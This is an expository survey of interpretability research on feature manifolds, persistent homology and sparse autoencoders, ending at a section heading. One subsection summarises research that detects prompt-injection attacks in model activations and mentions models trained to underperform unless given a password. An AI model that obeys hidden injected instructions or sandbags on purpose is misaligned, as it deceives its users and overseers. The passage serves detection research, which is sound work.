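A feature manifold is the curved set of activations that a feature traces out as its value changes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines it by a continuous map φ that gives each value z its own vector φ(z). Song release dates form a curve, times of year form a loop, and places on a map form a sheet. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the shape, which is 1 for a curve or loop and 2 for a sheet. The shape can bend through more dimensions than that. For example, a circle needs two and a helix needs three. Curvature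 measures how sharply the shape bends. A layer can hold curved features in superposition with other features.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Four days after Saturday is 5 + 4 = 9, and subtracting a full week leaves 2, which is Wednesday. This is addition modulo 7. To do it on a circle, place each number n at an angle of n × 360°/7 and add the angles of 5 and 4:

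257.1° + 205.7° = 462.9°

Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, the angle of 2.

A network stores each point by its coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it has to combine them with the formulas

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Each possible answer's score is then the dot product of its point with the resulting point. Here the answer 2 scores 1, and the next highest, 1 and 3, each score 0.62.

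Small networks trained only on modular addition do use circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that found two algorithms in such networks: the "clock", which adds numbers by adding their angles, and the "pizza", which uses the same circles differently. The network that Mackey and colleagues trained to add modulo 53 uses two circles, placing n at 10n/53 of a turn on one and 19n/53 of a turn on the other. With only one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.993. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1.83 for a wrong one, which widens the margin from 0.007 to about 0.17.

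Prieto and colleagues tested whether a modular addition network depends on its circles. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the circles' coordinates, removing over 90% of the dimensions, and to 3% when they removed only the circles.

### Days and months in language models

Two coordinates that form a picture when plotted together may still be separate features. Latitude and longitude, for example, can vary independently. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits the values the other can take.

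They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Grouping similar entries revealed circles for days and months in both models. They then asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?"

| Model | Day questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
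| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but performs at about chance level, so a circle alone is no evidence that a model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. They moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

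These models therefore read the starting day from the circle's plane. It is less clear whether they then add angles. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Feucht and others, which found that Llama uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

Gupta and colleagues also questioned whether positions between the days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's activation towards Sunday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in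 a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that left the model uncertain between two days did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. As a prompt became less certain, the activation usually stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre. When the researchers moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The same experiment at layer 28 gave smooth changes, but that layer is so close to the output that this may reflect little more than a gradual shift between words. The results favour seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are discrete, so this may not hold for continuous concepts such as colour or time.

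### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Character counts give a more detailed example. To predict text with a fixed line width, a language model must predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens without their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, does this. In one of their examples, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Counting the space before each word, "tin" takes 4 characters and fits, while "aluminum" takes 9 and does not.

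Several attention heads in the first layer estimate how many characters the line contains. Each responds to a different range of distances from the last newline. Roughly, a head multiplies the number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the lines point in different directions, so the sum of the outputs traces a curve. Heads in the next layer sharpen the estimate.

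The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. In three of those dimensions, the curve looks something like a helix, a shape that earlier studies had found for numbers in arithmetic. A helix is a circle stretched along a straight direction, so it can represent both a number's remainder and its size. With a period of 10, for instance, the angle would give the last digit and the height would give the size.

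A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but that result alone is not enough to conclude that the model stores the count along a line.

**Comparing.** The newline token at the end of the previous line carries a similar curve for the line width. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, compare the two. A simplified version with circles shows how. If count i is at angle iθ and width k is at angle kθ, a head can rotate the count by a further εθ before taking the dot product, which is then

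cos((k − i − ε)θ)

The dot product is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay on a straight line, it would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak near the end of the line.

A single boundary head's response rises and then falls, so it can give similar outputs for different numbers of remaining characters, as the first head does for 5 and 17. Other heads use different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes these cases.

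Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the next word fits from cases where the line must break, and a weighted sum can detect which side a case is on. On real text, such a boundary separated newlines from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where guessing would score 0.5.

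Gurnee and colleagues tested the account with interventions. Deleting the six-dimensional count subspace had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only those six dimensions.

Some of the counting heads also attend to the symbols "@@", which mark positions in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect on the prediction, and the few that seriously disrupted it were mainly code symbols. This is good evidence that the heads measure distance from the newline, but it does not test the shape of the curve. The account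 also does not explain how the model combines the lengths of several previous lines into one width.

### Attempts in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best linear probe for the count (R²) | Layer of best probe |
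|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across four sizes | 0.363 | 6 |

The models that broke lines well had smooth, ordered curves, while GPT-2's curve was much less regular. Size does not explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 model is bigger than Pythia-410m.

This reproduces the curve but not the mechanism. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, and it used only one line width, so it could not show how a model compares the count with different widths. The shape is also weak evidence by itself, because almost any smoothly changing sequence looks curved when plotted along its main directions of variation.

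A model can also contain curved representations without relying mainly on them. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decides which number is larger. They found curved geometry, but the model relied largely on linear representations. This makes sense because comparing sizes needs only an output that increases with the number.

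### Why a curve separates more values than a line

Suppose a layer has to store 150 counts as vectors no longer than 1. The table gives the distance between neighbouring counts when they are evenly spaced.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through zero | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two circles, with 1 turn and 12 turns | 4 | 0.35 |

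In the last row, the fast circle separates neighbours, and the slow circle separates counts that are a full turn of the fast circle apart. Neighbours are 26 times further apart on the four-dimensional curve than on the line, and no other pair on the curve is closer together than neighbours are. A longer line would also help, but the rescaling of the residual stream limits how much.

A drawback is that some distant counts look similar. On the two circles, counts 6 apart have a cosine similarity of about −0.01, but counts 12 apart have one of 0.92. Haiku's count vectors have a weaker form of this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They show that ringing appears whenever one compresses vectors that resemble only their neighbours into a few dimensions as accurately as possible.

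Curves also allow more kinds of linear readout. On a curve, a weighted sum of activations can be highest for the 1970s and lower on either side, whereas along a straight line it can only rise or fall. Modell's probe uses this connection. It searches for every function of a value that a linear decoder can read, then reconstructs the curve from those functions. In Llama 2 7B's activations for the titles of songs, films and books, the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s were roughly separable. Adding the curve's vector for a chosen year, at least in the first half of the network, made the model more likely to give a release date near that year.

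### Why sparse dictionaries cut curves into pieces

A sparse autoencoder is trained to use as few dictionary entries as possible for each activation. If ten entries point to evenly spaced places on a circle and only the closest is active, the error is at most 31% of the radius. With the two closest active, the error can be zero. Training therefore favors spreading entries along the curve, with each covering a short stretch.

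Haiku's count curve fits this description. Ten dictionary features cover the 150 counts, with two or three active at a time. One responds to roughly 35–55 characters and the next to 45–65. Seen separately, the features look like ten concepts. Describing how the model compares the count with the line width then requires listing many interactions between them, while a description of the same computation in terms of the curve is shorter.

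In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish this tiling from a second solution, in which a small group of dictionary entries spans the whole space containing the curve. Mackey and colleagues found tiling in their addition network, where 22 of 28 entries covered the surface formed by the two circles.

### Circles that come from word statistics

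In March 2026, Prieto and colleagues proposed that some of these shapes come instead from how often concepts appear together in text. January appears with December and February more often than with August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the main directions of variation are a sine wave and a cosine wave over the twelve months. Plotting the months along these two directions gives a circle.

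Prieto and colleagues found this circle of months in the raw word counts from Wikipedia, before training any network. A network that had to compress the word lists reproduced it. On their account, each month is a separate yes-or-no feature, which they call a presence-coding feature. The circle would then appear because the network saves space by giving correlated features similar vectors.

Value-coding features, by contrast, represent a quantity that the network needs for a calculation. One network trained on modular addition saw each pair of numbers only once, so no numbers were correlated in the data, but it still formed circles. Another network, which learned to say which of two US cities lies further north or west, stored the cities' coordinates. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities not used to fit it with an R² of 0.98.

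Several observations can help to separate the two explanations:

- **Co-occurrence.** If the data contain no correlations that match the shape, word statistics cannot explain it.
- **Spare capacity.** When Prieto and colleagues gave the compressing network more dimensions, the months' vectors became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. A shape that the network needs for a calculation should be less dependent on a shortage of space.
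- **New values.** A stored quantity should put values that the researcher held out in the right place, as with the cities.

The line-break curve looks like value coding. A token has exactly one character count, so counts cannot occur together as months do, and the boundary heads use the curve's geometry. The weekday circle is harder to classify. Its seven separate states fit presence coding, but the interventions show that some models use its plane. Both interpretations can be true, since a network could learn to calculate with a shape that first arose from word statistics.

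### Testing a proposed shape

Supervised multidimensional scaling, introduced by Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compares several candidate shapes on the same activations. Each candidate is a rule for the distance between two values. With dates numbered from 0 to 1 over the year, a line puts 1 January and 31 December a distance of 1 apart, while a circle puts them almost together. The method then works as follows:

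1. Find the linear projection, here to three dimensions, in which distances between activations best match the candidate's distances.
2. Project activations that were not used in step 1.
3. Compute the stress, the sum of squared errors in distance divided by the sum of squared target distances. Lower stress means a better fit.

A circle usually fitted best when the model had to compare birthdays. When the same sentences ended with a question about who was born in a particular season, the activations at the end of the prompt fitted separate clusters better. The shape therefore depends on the task as well as the concept. Shuffled labels gave much higher stress, so the method does not always find a good fit. Adding noise to the fitted subspace reduced the model's accuracy, while adding it to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

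The stress scores of competing shapes were often close, and Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to choose the best-fitting one. That shape is also only the best of those they proposed. Concepts with few values need particular care because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, some linear projection can usually send the averages for the seven days of the week to any seven points in a plane, in any order. Testing on new sentences about the same days would not reveal this problem. Engels and colleagues reduced the risk by fitting their circle within the five main directions of variation.

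The tangent-space method of Mackey and colleagues does not require a list of candidates. It splits an activation into one part for features on rays and a perpendicular part for features on circles. The directions of small changes that define this split are hard to find. Using an activation's nearest neighbours gave noisy results, because neighbours can differ in several unrelated features. It worked better to start from similar token vectors at the input and calculate how small changes there move the deeper activation.

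On arithmetic prompts, using only the perpendicular part made intermediate results easier to decode in OLMo-2 7B, which suggests that they lie on a curve. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, using either part alone made them harder to decode. The split depends on where the origin is, and shapes other than circles can have components in both parts. Even a clean result shows only that a feature is curved, so identifying a loop requires another method, such as persistent homology.

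## Counting clusters and loops with persistent homology

Persistent homology counts the clusters, loops and hollow spaces in a set of points at every distance scale. Unlike supervised multidimensional scaling, it needs neither labels nor a list of candidate shapes. In interpretability research, the points are usually activation vectors, one per input.

### From points to a barcode

The most common version of the algorithm has five steps:

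1. Choose a distance ε, starting at 0.
2. Join every pair of points that lie at most ε apart.
3. Wherever three points are all within ε of each other, fill in the triangle. Do the same for tetrahedra and larger groups. Mathematicians call these pieces simplices and the whole structure a Vietoris–Rips complex.
4. Count the connected components, and the loops that no set of filled triangles covers.
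5. Raise ε, and record the value at which each component or loop appears and vanishes.

For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the counts change only twice:

| ε | What the algorithm adds | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four separate corners | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | The diagonals and the triangles they complete | 1 | 0 |

A barcode shows each component or loop as a bar that runs from the ε where it appears to the ε where it vanishes. The square has four component bars that start at 0. Three end at 1, when the corners merge, and one never ends. The only loop bar runs from 1 to 1.41. Researchers usually read long bars as structure and short ones as noise.

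Older clustering methods could already provide everything the component bars contain. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIPS* that the bars' lengths are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. Persistent homology adds information about loops and hollow spaces.

A 2007 theorem by Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer guarantees that small changes in the points change the barcode only a little. If no point moves by more than η, no distance changes by more than 2η. We can then pair the bars of the old and new barcodes so that their starts and ends each differ by at most 2η, and any bar without a partner is at most 4η long. The square's loop bar is 0.41 long, so the loop must survive if no corner moves by more than 0.1.

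The theorem gives no such guarantee when a new point lands far from the others. A point added at the centre of the square is 0.71 from every corner. When the sides appear at ε = 1, each one forms a filled triangle with the centre, so the loop never exists.

### Do layers simplify the shape of a class?

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) proposed that classifiers work by simplifying the topology of each class. They built three data sets with known shapes. One consisted of nine pairs of interlocking rings, with one ring of each pair in each class. They trained at least 30 networks of each design to almost perfect accuracy, then counted the components and holes in a class after every layer.

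The counts fell with depth, usually to one component and no holes. They fell fastest in ReLU networks and slowest in tanh networks. A ReLU can send many points to the same place, which can merge components and close holes. The tanh function is continuous and invertible, so in exact arithmetic it cannot do either. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that rounding errors make these changes possible in tanh networks. Alternatively, saturated units may squeeze separate pieces so close together that the measurement no longer distinguishes them, much as binning grouped nearby values together in the estimates of mutual information.

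They repeated the experiment on real data, including handwritten zeros from MNIST. The table gives the total number of components, loops and hollow spaces at three scales.

| Scale | Input | ReLU, layer 5 | ReLU, layer 10 | Tanh, layer 5 | Tanh, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 525 | 6 | 1 | 145 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The simplification is large at the finest scale, but at the coarsest the zeros form a single piece from the start, so there is nothing to simplify. With the artificial data, the researchers could choose the scale that recovered the known shape, but the true shape of the set of handwritten zeros is unknown. ReLU layers with random weights also merge points, so some of the simplification may not depend on training.

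### Barcodes of weights

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, applied the method to a network's weights, which requires no input data. They treat each layer as a graph whose nodes are units and whose edges are weights. After dividing the size of every weight by the largest in the network, they add edges from strongest to weakest and note the weight w at which each pair of components merges. The layer's neural persistence is

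(Σ (1 − w)²)^½

where the sum runs over the merges. For example, suppose inputs 1 and 2 connect to outputs 1 and 2 with these weights:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Input 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The merges happen at 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the last edge joins units that are already connected. The neural persistence is √(0 + 0.04 + 0.25) ≈ 0.54.

Rieck and colleagues used neural persistence to decide when to stop training. The usual method sets aside some labelled data and stops when performance on it no longer improves. They instead stopped when neural persistence no longer rose, which required no such data. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, their method stopped training half an epoch earlier on average across 625 settings and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points.

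This worked, but probably not because of topology. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys any pattern in how they connect units. In layers after the first, shuffling made no statistically detectable difference to neural persistence. The measure tracked the variance of the weights, which takes much less computation. Stopping training based on the variance took two more epochs on average and gave slightly higher accuracy. Girrbach and colleagues also designed a measure that follows paths through the whole network and depends less on variance, but it was no better as a stopping criterion.

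### Prompts with hidden instructions

Language models can follow instructions that an attacker hides in a document. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) compared activations on clean prompts and on poisoned prompts, which contained such an attack, in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They represented each prompt as a point, the activation vector at its last token. For each layer they examined, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 of 4,096 poisoned ones, and computed a barcode for each sample.

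The poisoned activations were further apart, so their components merged at larger distances. They generally had fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. There were exceptions, such as in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the difference in the number of loops changed direction between layers. Fay and colleagues report a similar pattern in two models they had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password.

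A classifier using summaries of the barcodes separated clean from poisoned samples perfectly at all five layers tested in Mistral 7B. A simple linear method applied directly to the activations was 99.5% accurate at layer 1 and 100% accurate at the other four. This comparison favours the barcodes, because each one summarises 4,096 prompts while the linear method classified prompts one at a time. A linear rule that classifies 99.5% of single activations correctly should almost never misclassify the average of 4,096.

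The perfect score also calls for caution because the classifier's test samples share many prompts with its training samples. Sixty-four non-overlapping samples of 4,096 prompts would require about 262,000 prompts per class, but the whole data set has about 62,000.

Fay and colleagues say that they mainly aim to describe how the attacks change the activations, and that the barcodes complement linear methods. The most informative statistic was the average distance at which components merge. This equals the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, so much of the finding is about the spacing of the points.

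They also built a set of points with one point for each unit, using the unit's activations in two consecutive layers as coordinates. Clean prompts gave more complex loops than poisoned ones in early layers, but this reversed deeper in the network. Randomly reassigning the units in one layer removed the difference, so it depends on how units are paired across the two layers.

### Changes during fine-tuning

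In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower goal, in this case helpful answers, harmless answers or both. The points were last-token activations on a fixed set of 250 prompts. They measured change as the Wasserstein distance between the loop barcodes of consecutive checkpoints. This distance is the smallest total adjustment needed to turn one set of bars into the other.

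Most of the change came early. In three of the models, it peaked within about the first 20 training steps. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and goal, the change was significantly more concentrated in the first third of training than when the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints.

Three simpler statistics showed the same burst: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between points. They soon returned to baseline, while the barcodes kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology detects a reorganisation that the simpler statistics miss. This is possible, but the Wasserstein distance adds up changes in all the bars, so small shifts in many meaningless loops could keep it high. A cloud of random Gaussian points of the same size and dimension had about 238 loops.

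During the burst, the barcodes did not distinguish the three training goals (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998 across the three models with repeated runs). The barcodes differed between goals later, but that result comes from one run per goal. The burst also does not mark the point at which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. In the three models with no previous instruction training, the refusal rate stayed at about 2–3% throughout.

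### Tokens and concepts as points

*TIPS* aims to detect questions that are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. It treats the activations of each question's tokens at one layer as a separate set of points. Using seven numbers from the component and loop barcodes, it achieved an average F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 78.6% on a yes-or-no version of the task, compared with 75.5% for the strongest alternative. With nine categories, the scores were 39.4% and 36.6%.

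Jiang and colleagues then used the barcodes to make the models ask for clarification or decline to answer. For each new question, they found training questions with similar barcodes, some of which the model had handled cautiously and others it had simply answered. They added the difference between the two groups' average activations to the model's activations on the new question. Appropriate responses rose from 27% to 51%. The barcodes helped choose the examples, but the intervention was an ordinary vector and did not change any particular loop.

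Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, made the barcode itself the thing to edit. Their points are concepts. Each concept has a score m, which measures how much better a probe predicts it from the activations than a constant guess does. Two concepts also have an interaction ρ between 0 and 1, which measures how much of one concept's score disappears when LEACE removes the other. The strength of their link is

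s = ρ × min(m₁, m₂)

Suppose a layer encodes the type of bird in a photograph with a score of 0.6 and the background with a score of 0.8, and their interaction is 0.5. The link strength is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. As the threshold falls from the highest value, one component appears at 0.8, another appears at 0.6, and they merge at 0.3. To separate the concepts, Pont and Garth set a lower target for the merge and train a transformation of the activations until the barcode matches the target.

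They tested this on image and text data sets, each with a task and an unwanted concept. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 13.7% after removing the background with LEACE alone. Separating the concepts first raised it to 74.5%. The average gain across seven removal methods and four data sets was 21.9 percentage points.

These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence that topology is useful. Two concepts can merge only once, so the barcode contains just their two scores and the strength of their link. One could set targets for those numbers without computing a barcode. The barcode matters more with many concepts, because it keeps only the links that cause merges. For 20 concepts, that is 19 of 190 links.

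Pont and Garth used up to 20 concepts when training two small image classifiers to imitate a larger one. In one small network, their method preserved the larger network's concepts better than any alternative (60.1% against 54.5% for the next best). In the other, a simpler method that matches similarities between images preserved the concepts better and gave higher accuracy.

### Noise, distances and computing cost

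High-dimensional noise can hide a loop. If many points lie on a circle of radius 1 and each of their 4,096 coordinates receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise adds about 2 × 0.1² × 4,096 ≈ 82 to every squared distance. Close neighbours are then about 9.05 apart, and opposite points, previously 2 apart, are about 9.27 apart. If the noise added exactly the same amount to every squared distance, the loop's bar would shrink from about 1.73 to 0.16. In practice each distance also varies randomly by about 0.1, which is enough to create spurious loops with bars of similar length.

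The stability theorem still holds here. Each point has moved by about 6.4, so the change is not small.

*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) finds that a few tens of noisy dimensions cause serious problems for standard persistent homology. Spectral distances, which are computed from the graph of each point's nearest neighbours, work in more than ten times as many dimensions before they fail too. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) shows that small samples make barcodes unreliable under such noise, and that first reducing the data to its main directions of variation can help. The problem may be milder in practice because activations may vary mostly in far fewer directions than the layer has units, but researchers have to check this.

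The barcode also depends on the distance measure. If we stretch one axis of the unit square by a factor of three, the loop appears at 3 and vanishes at 3.16. Its bar shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16, even if the next layer compensates for the stretch so the network's behaviour stays the same.

The computation required limits the sample size. A set of 4,096 points has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion possible triangles, and doubling the number of points multiplies the number of triangles by about eight. Researchers therefore use samples and rarely look for holes of higher dimension than loops. Sparse samples can leave gaps that look like holes, and a few stray points can fill a real one.

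### From a barcode to an explanation

A barcode does not record which point is which, so it is useful for comparing sets of points that have no natural correspondence. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses barcodes to compare concepts from five different domains, with random representations as a control.

For the same reason, a barcode cannot show what a loop represents. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 give a loop bar from 0.87 to 1.95. If the points are the days of the week, the barcode is the same whether the days are arranged around the circle in calendar or alphabetical order. Fay and colleagues do not try to interpret the loops they found.

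To interpret a loop, researchers must find the activations that form it and examine the inputs that produced them. Some property of the inputs, such as the day or month, should change steadily around the loop, and new inputs should fall where their value of that property predicts. Comparison with a randomly initialized network shows whether the loop depends on training.

A network may not use a loop in its calculations, even if the loop is meaningful. Researchers had already found the circle of months by other methods. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle to how often months occur together in text. Prieto and colleagues also proposed this explanation. Testing whether a network uses the circle requires interventions like those on the circle of weekdays.

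## Latent-variable models and sparse autoencoders

A barcode describes how activations are arranged, but not what produced the arrangement. A latent-variable model starts from an assumption about exactly that. It treats the data as the product of hidden causes, which nobody observes directly, and tries to work back to them. Suppose a text's formality and positivity both shape an activation vector x. A simple model is

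x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the two causes in this text, and d₁ and d₂ are the directions along which they move the activations. On this view, a good representation has one coordinate for each cause. Sparse autoencoders rest on a model of this kind, and they inherit its main difficulty, which is that different sets of causes can produce the same data.

### Why Gaussian causes have no preferred axes

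Suppose formality and positivity are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(a₁² + a₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from zero, so it looks the same from every angle. Now turn the axes by 45° to define two other causes:

r₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and r₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2

These are also independent standard Gaussians, and they give the same activations:

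x = r₁(d₁ + d₂)/√2 + r₂(d₂ − d₁)/√2

A model whose causes are formality and positivity therefore predicts the same data as one whose causes are "positive and formal" and "positive but informal". Rotating the causes by any other angle gives a model that predicts the data equally well, and more texts cannot show which model is right. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces this problem back decades, to classical factor analysis.

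In nonlinear models, the problem remains even if the causes are not Gaussian. One can reshape each cause into a Gaussian, rotate, and reshape the results back. The new causes are independent and have the original distributions, but each is a mixture of the old ones, and a different nonlinear function turns them into the same data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that, without labels, learning a representation with one cause per coordinate requires assumptions about both the model and the data. In the paper's experiments, the successful models also seemed impossible to identify without labels.

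### Assumptions that fix the axes

In the linear case, the true directions can be identified if the causes are independent and not Gaussian, as independent component analysis assumes. If each of the two causes is absent from 90% of texts, 18% of texts contain exactly one cause and 1% contain both. About 95% of the nonzero activations then lie exactly along the true directions, d₁ and d₂, and form two lines in a plot. A rotated model would need both of its causes to describe nearly every point.

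Extra information about each text, such as its genre, can also break the symmetry. Suppose the variance of positivity is 1 in news and 4 in reviews, and the variance of formality is 1 in both. The rotated causes are independent in news, but in reviews they have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only the original axes give independent causes in both genres. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes nonlinear models that use such auxiliary variables, usually by assuming that the causes are independent once the auxiliary variable is known. Interventions are more direct, because an experimenter who can change formality alone will see the activation in the linear model move along d₁.

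When each measurement depends on only a few causes, rotating the causes usually adds connections between causes and measurements. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses this to rule out rotations, even for Gaussian causes in a linear model. Sparse autoencoders rely on sparse activity instead of sparse connections. Only a few causes are active on any one input, though there may be a great many in total.

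Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that sparse activity can determine the causes even when they outnumber the layer's dimensions. Let the columns of a matrix D be the directions of M features, and let a list their strengths. The theorem assumes that:

- Every activation is exactly x = Da, with at most K active features and no negative strengths.
- The directions have length 1, and ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.
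- For every set of K features, the inputs produce such varied strengths that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

The second assumption guarantees that no activation has two different descriptions with K features each. If one did, the difference between the two descriptions would have at most 2K nonzero entries and D would map it to zero, which the assumption rules out.

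Another dictionary may meet the first two conditions with its own size and number of active features. If it also has M entries and uses at most K at a time, it must be the same dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than M entries, it needs at least 2K of them on some inputs. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves space, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, the new one and another for "no pavement".

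The third assumption is very demanding. With 100,000 features and K = 32, there are more than 10¹²⁴ sets of features, far more than any collection of texts could cover. The theorem shows that uniqueness is possible, but not that a trained network meets the conditions or that an autoencoder will find the right dictionary.

### From sparse causes to an autoencoder

Real activations will not fit such a model exactly, so sparse coding adds noise:

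x = Da + noise

Suppose the noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with variance σ², and each strength has a prior density proportional to exp(−aᵢ/c) for aᵢ ≥ 0, which makes small strengths more likely than large ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a given x is proportional to

exp(−‖x − Da‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−Σ aᵢ/c)

Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by σ² shows that the most probable a minimises

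½‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|, where λ = σ²/c

Classical sparse coding solves this problem separately for every x, which is too slow for billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder learns an encoder that estimates the answer in one step, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation:

a = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Da + b′

Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to minimise the average of ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|. The encoder only approximates inference, because it gives a single estimate instead of a range of plausible ones, and because a single layer may be too simple to find the best one. Training usually also fixes the length of each column of D at 1. Barez and colleagues explain that the autoencoder could otherwise halve every strength and double every column, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

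The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose one entry points exactly along x and its true strength is 1. With λ = 0.3, the autoencoder minimises

½(1 − a)² + 0.3|a|

For positive a, the slope is −(1 − a) + 0.3, which is zero at a = 0.7. The entry is certainly present, but the autoencoder underestimates it by 30%, an effect called shrinkage.

Two common variants avoid it. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each entry a learned threshold, below which its value becomes zero and above which it stays unchanged. Its penalty depends on how many entries are active, not on how strong they are. For three perpendicular entries, the results are:

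| True strength | Penalty of 0.3 | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TopK drops the second entry only because it has already kept the maximum number of entries for that input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead, so some inputs can use more entries than others.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

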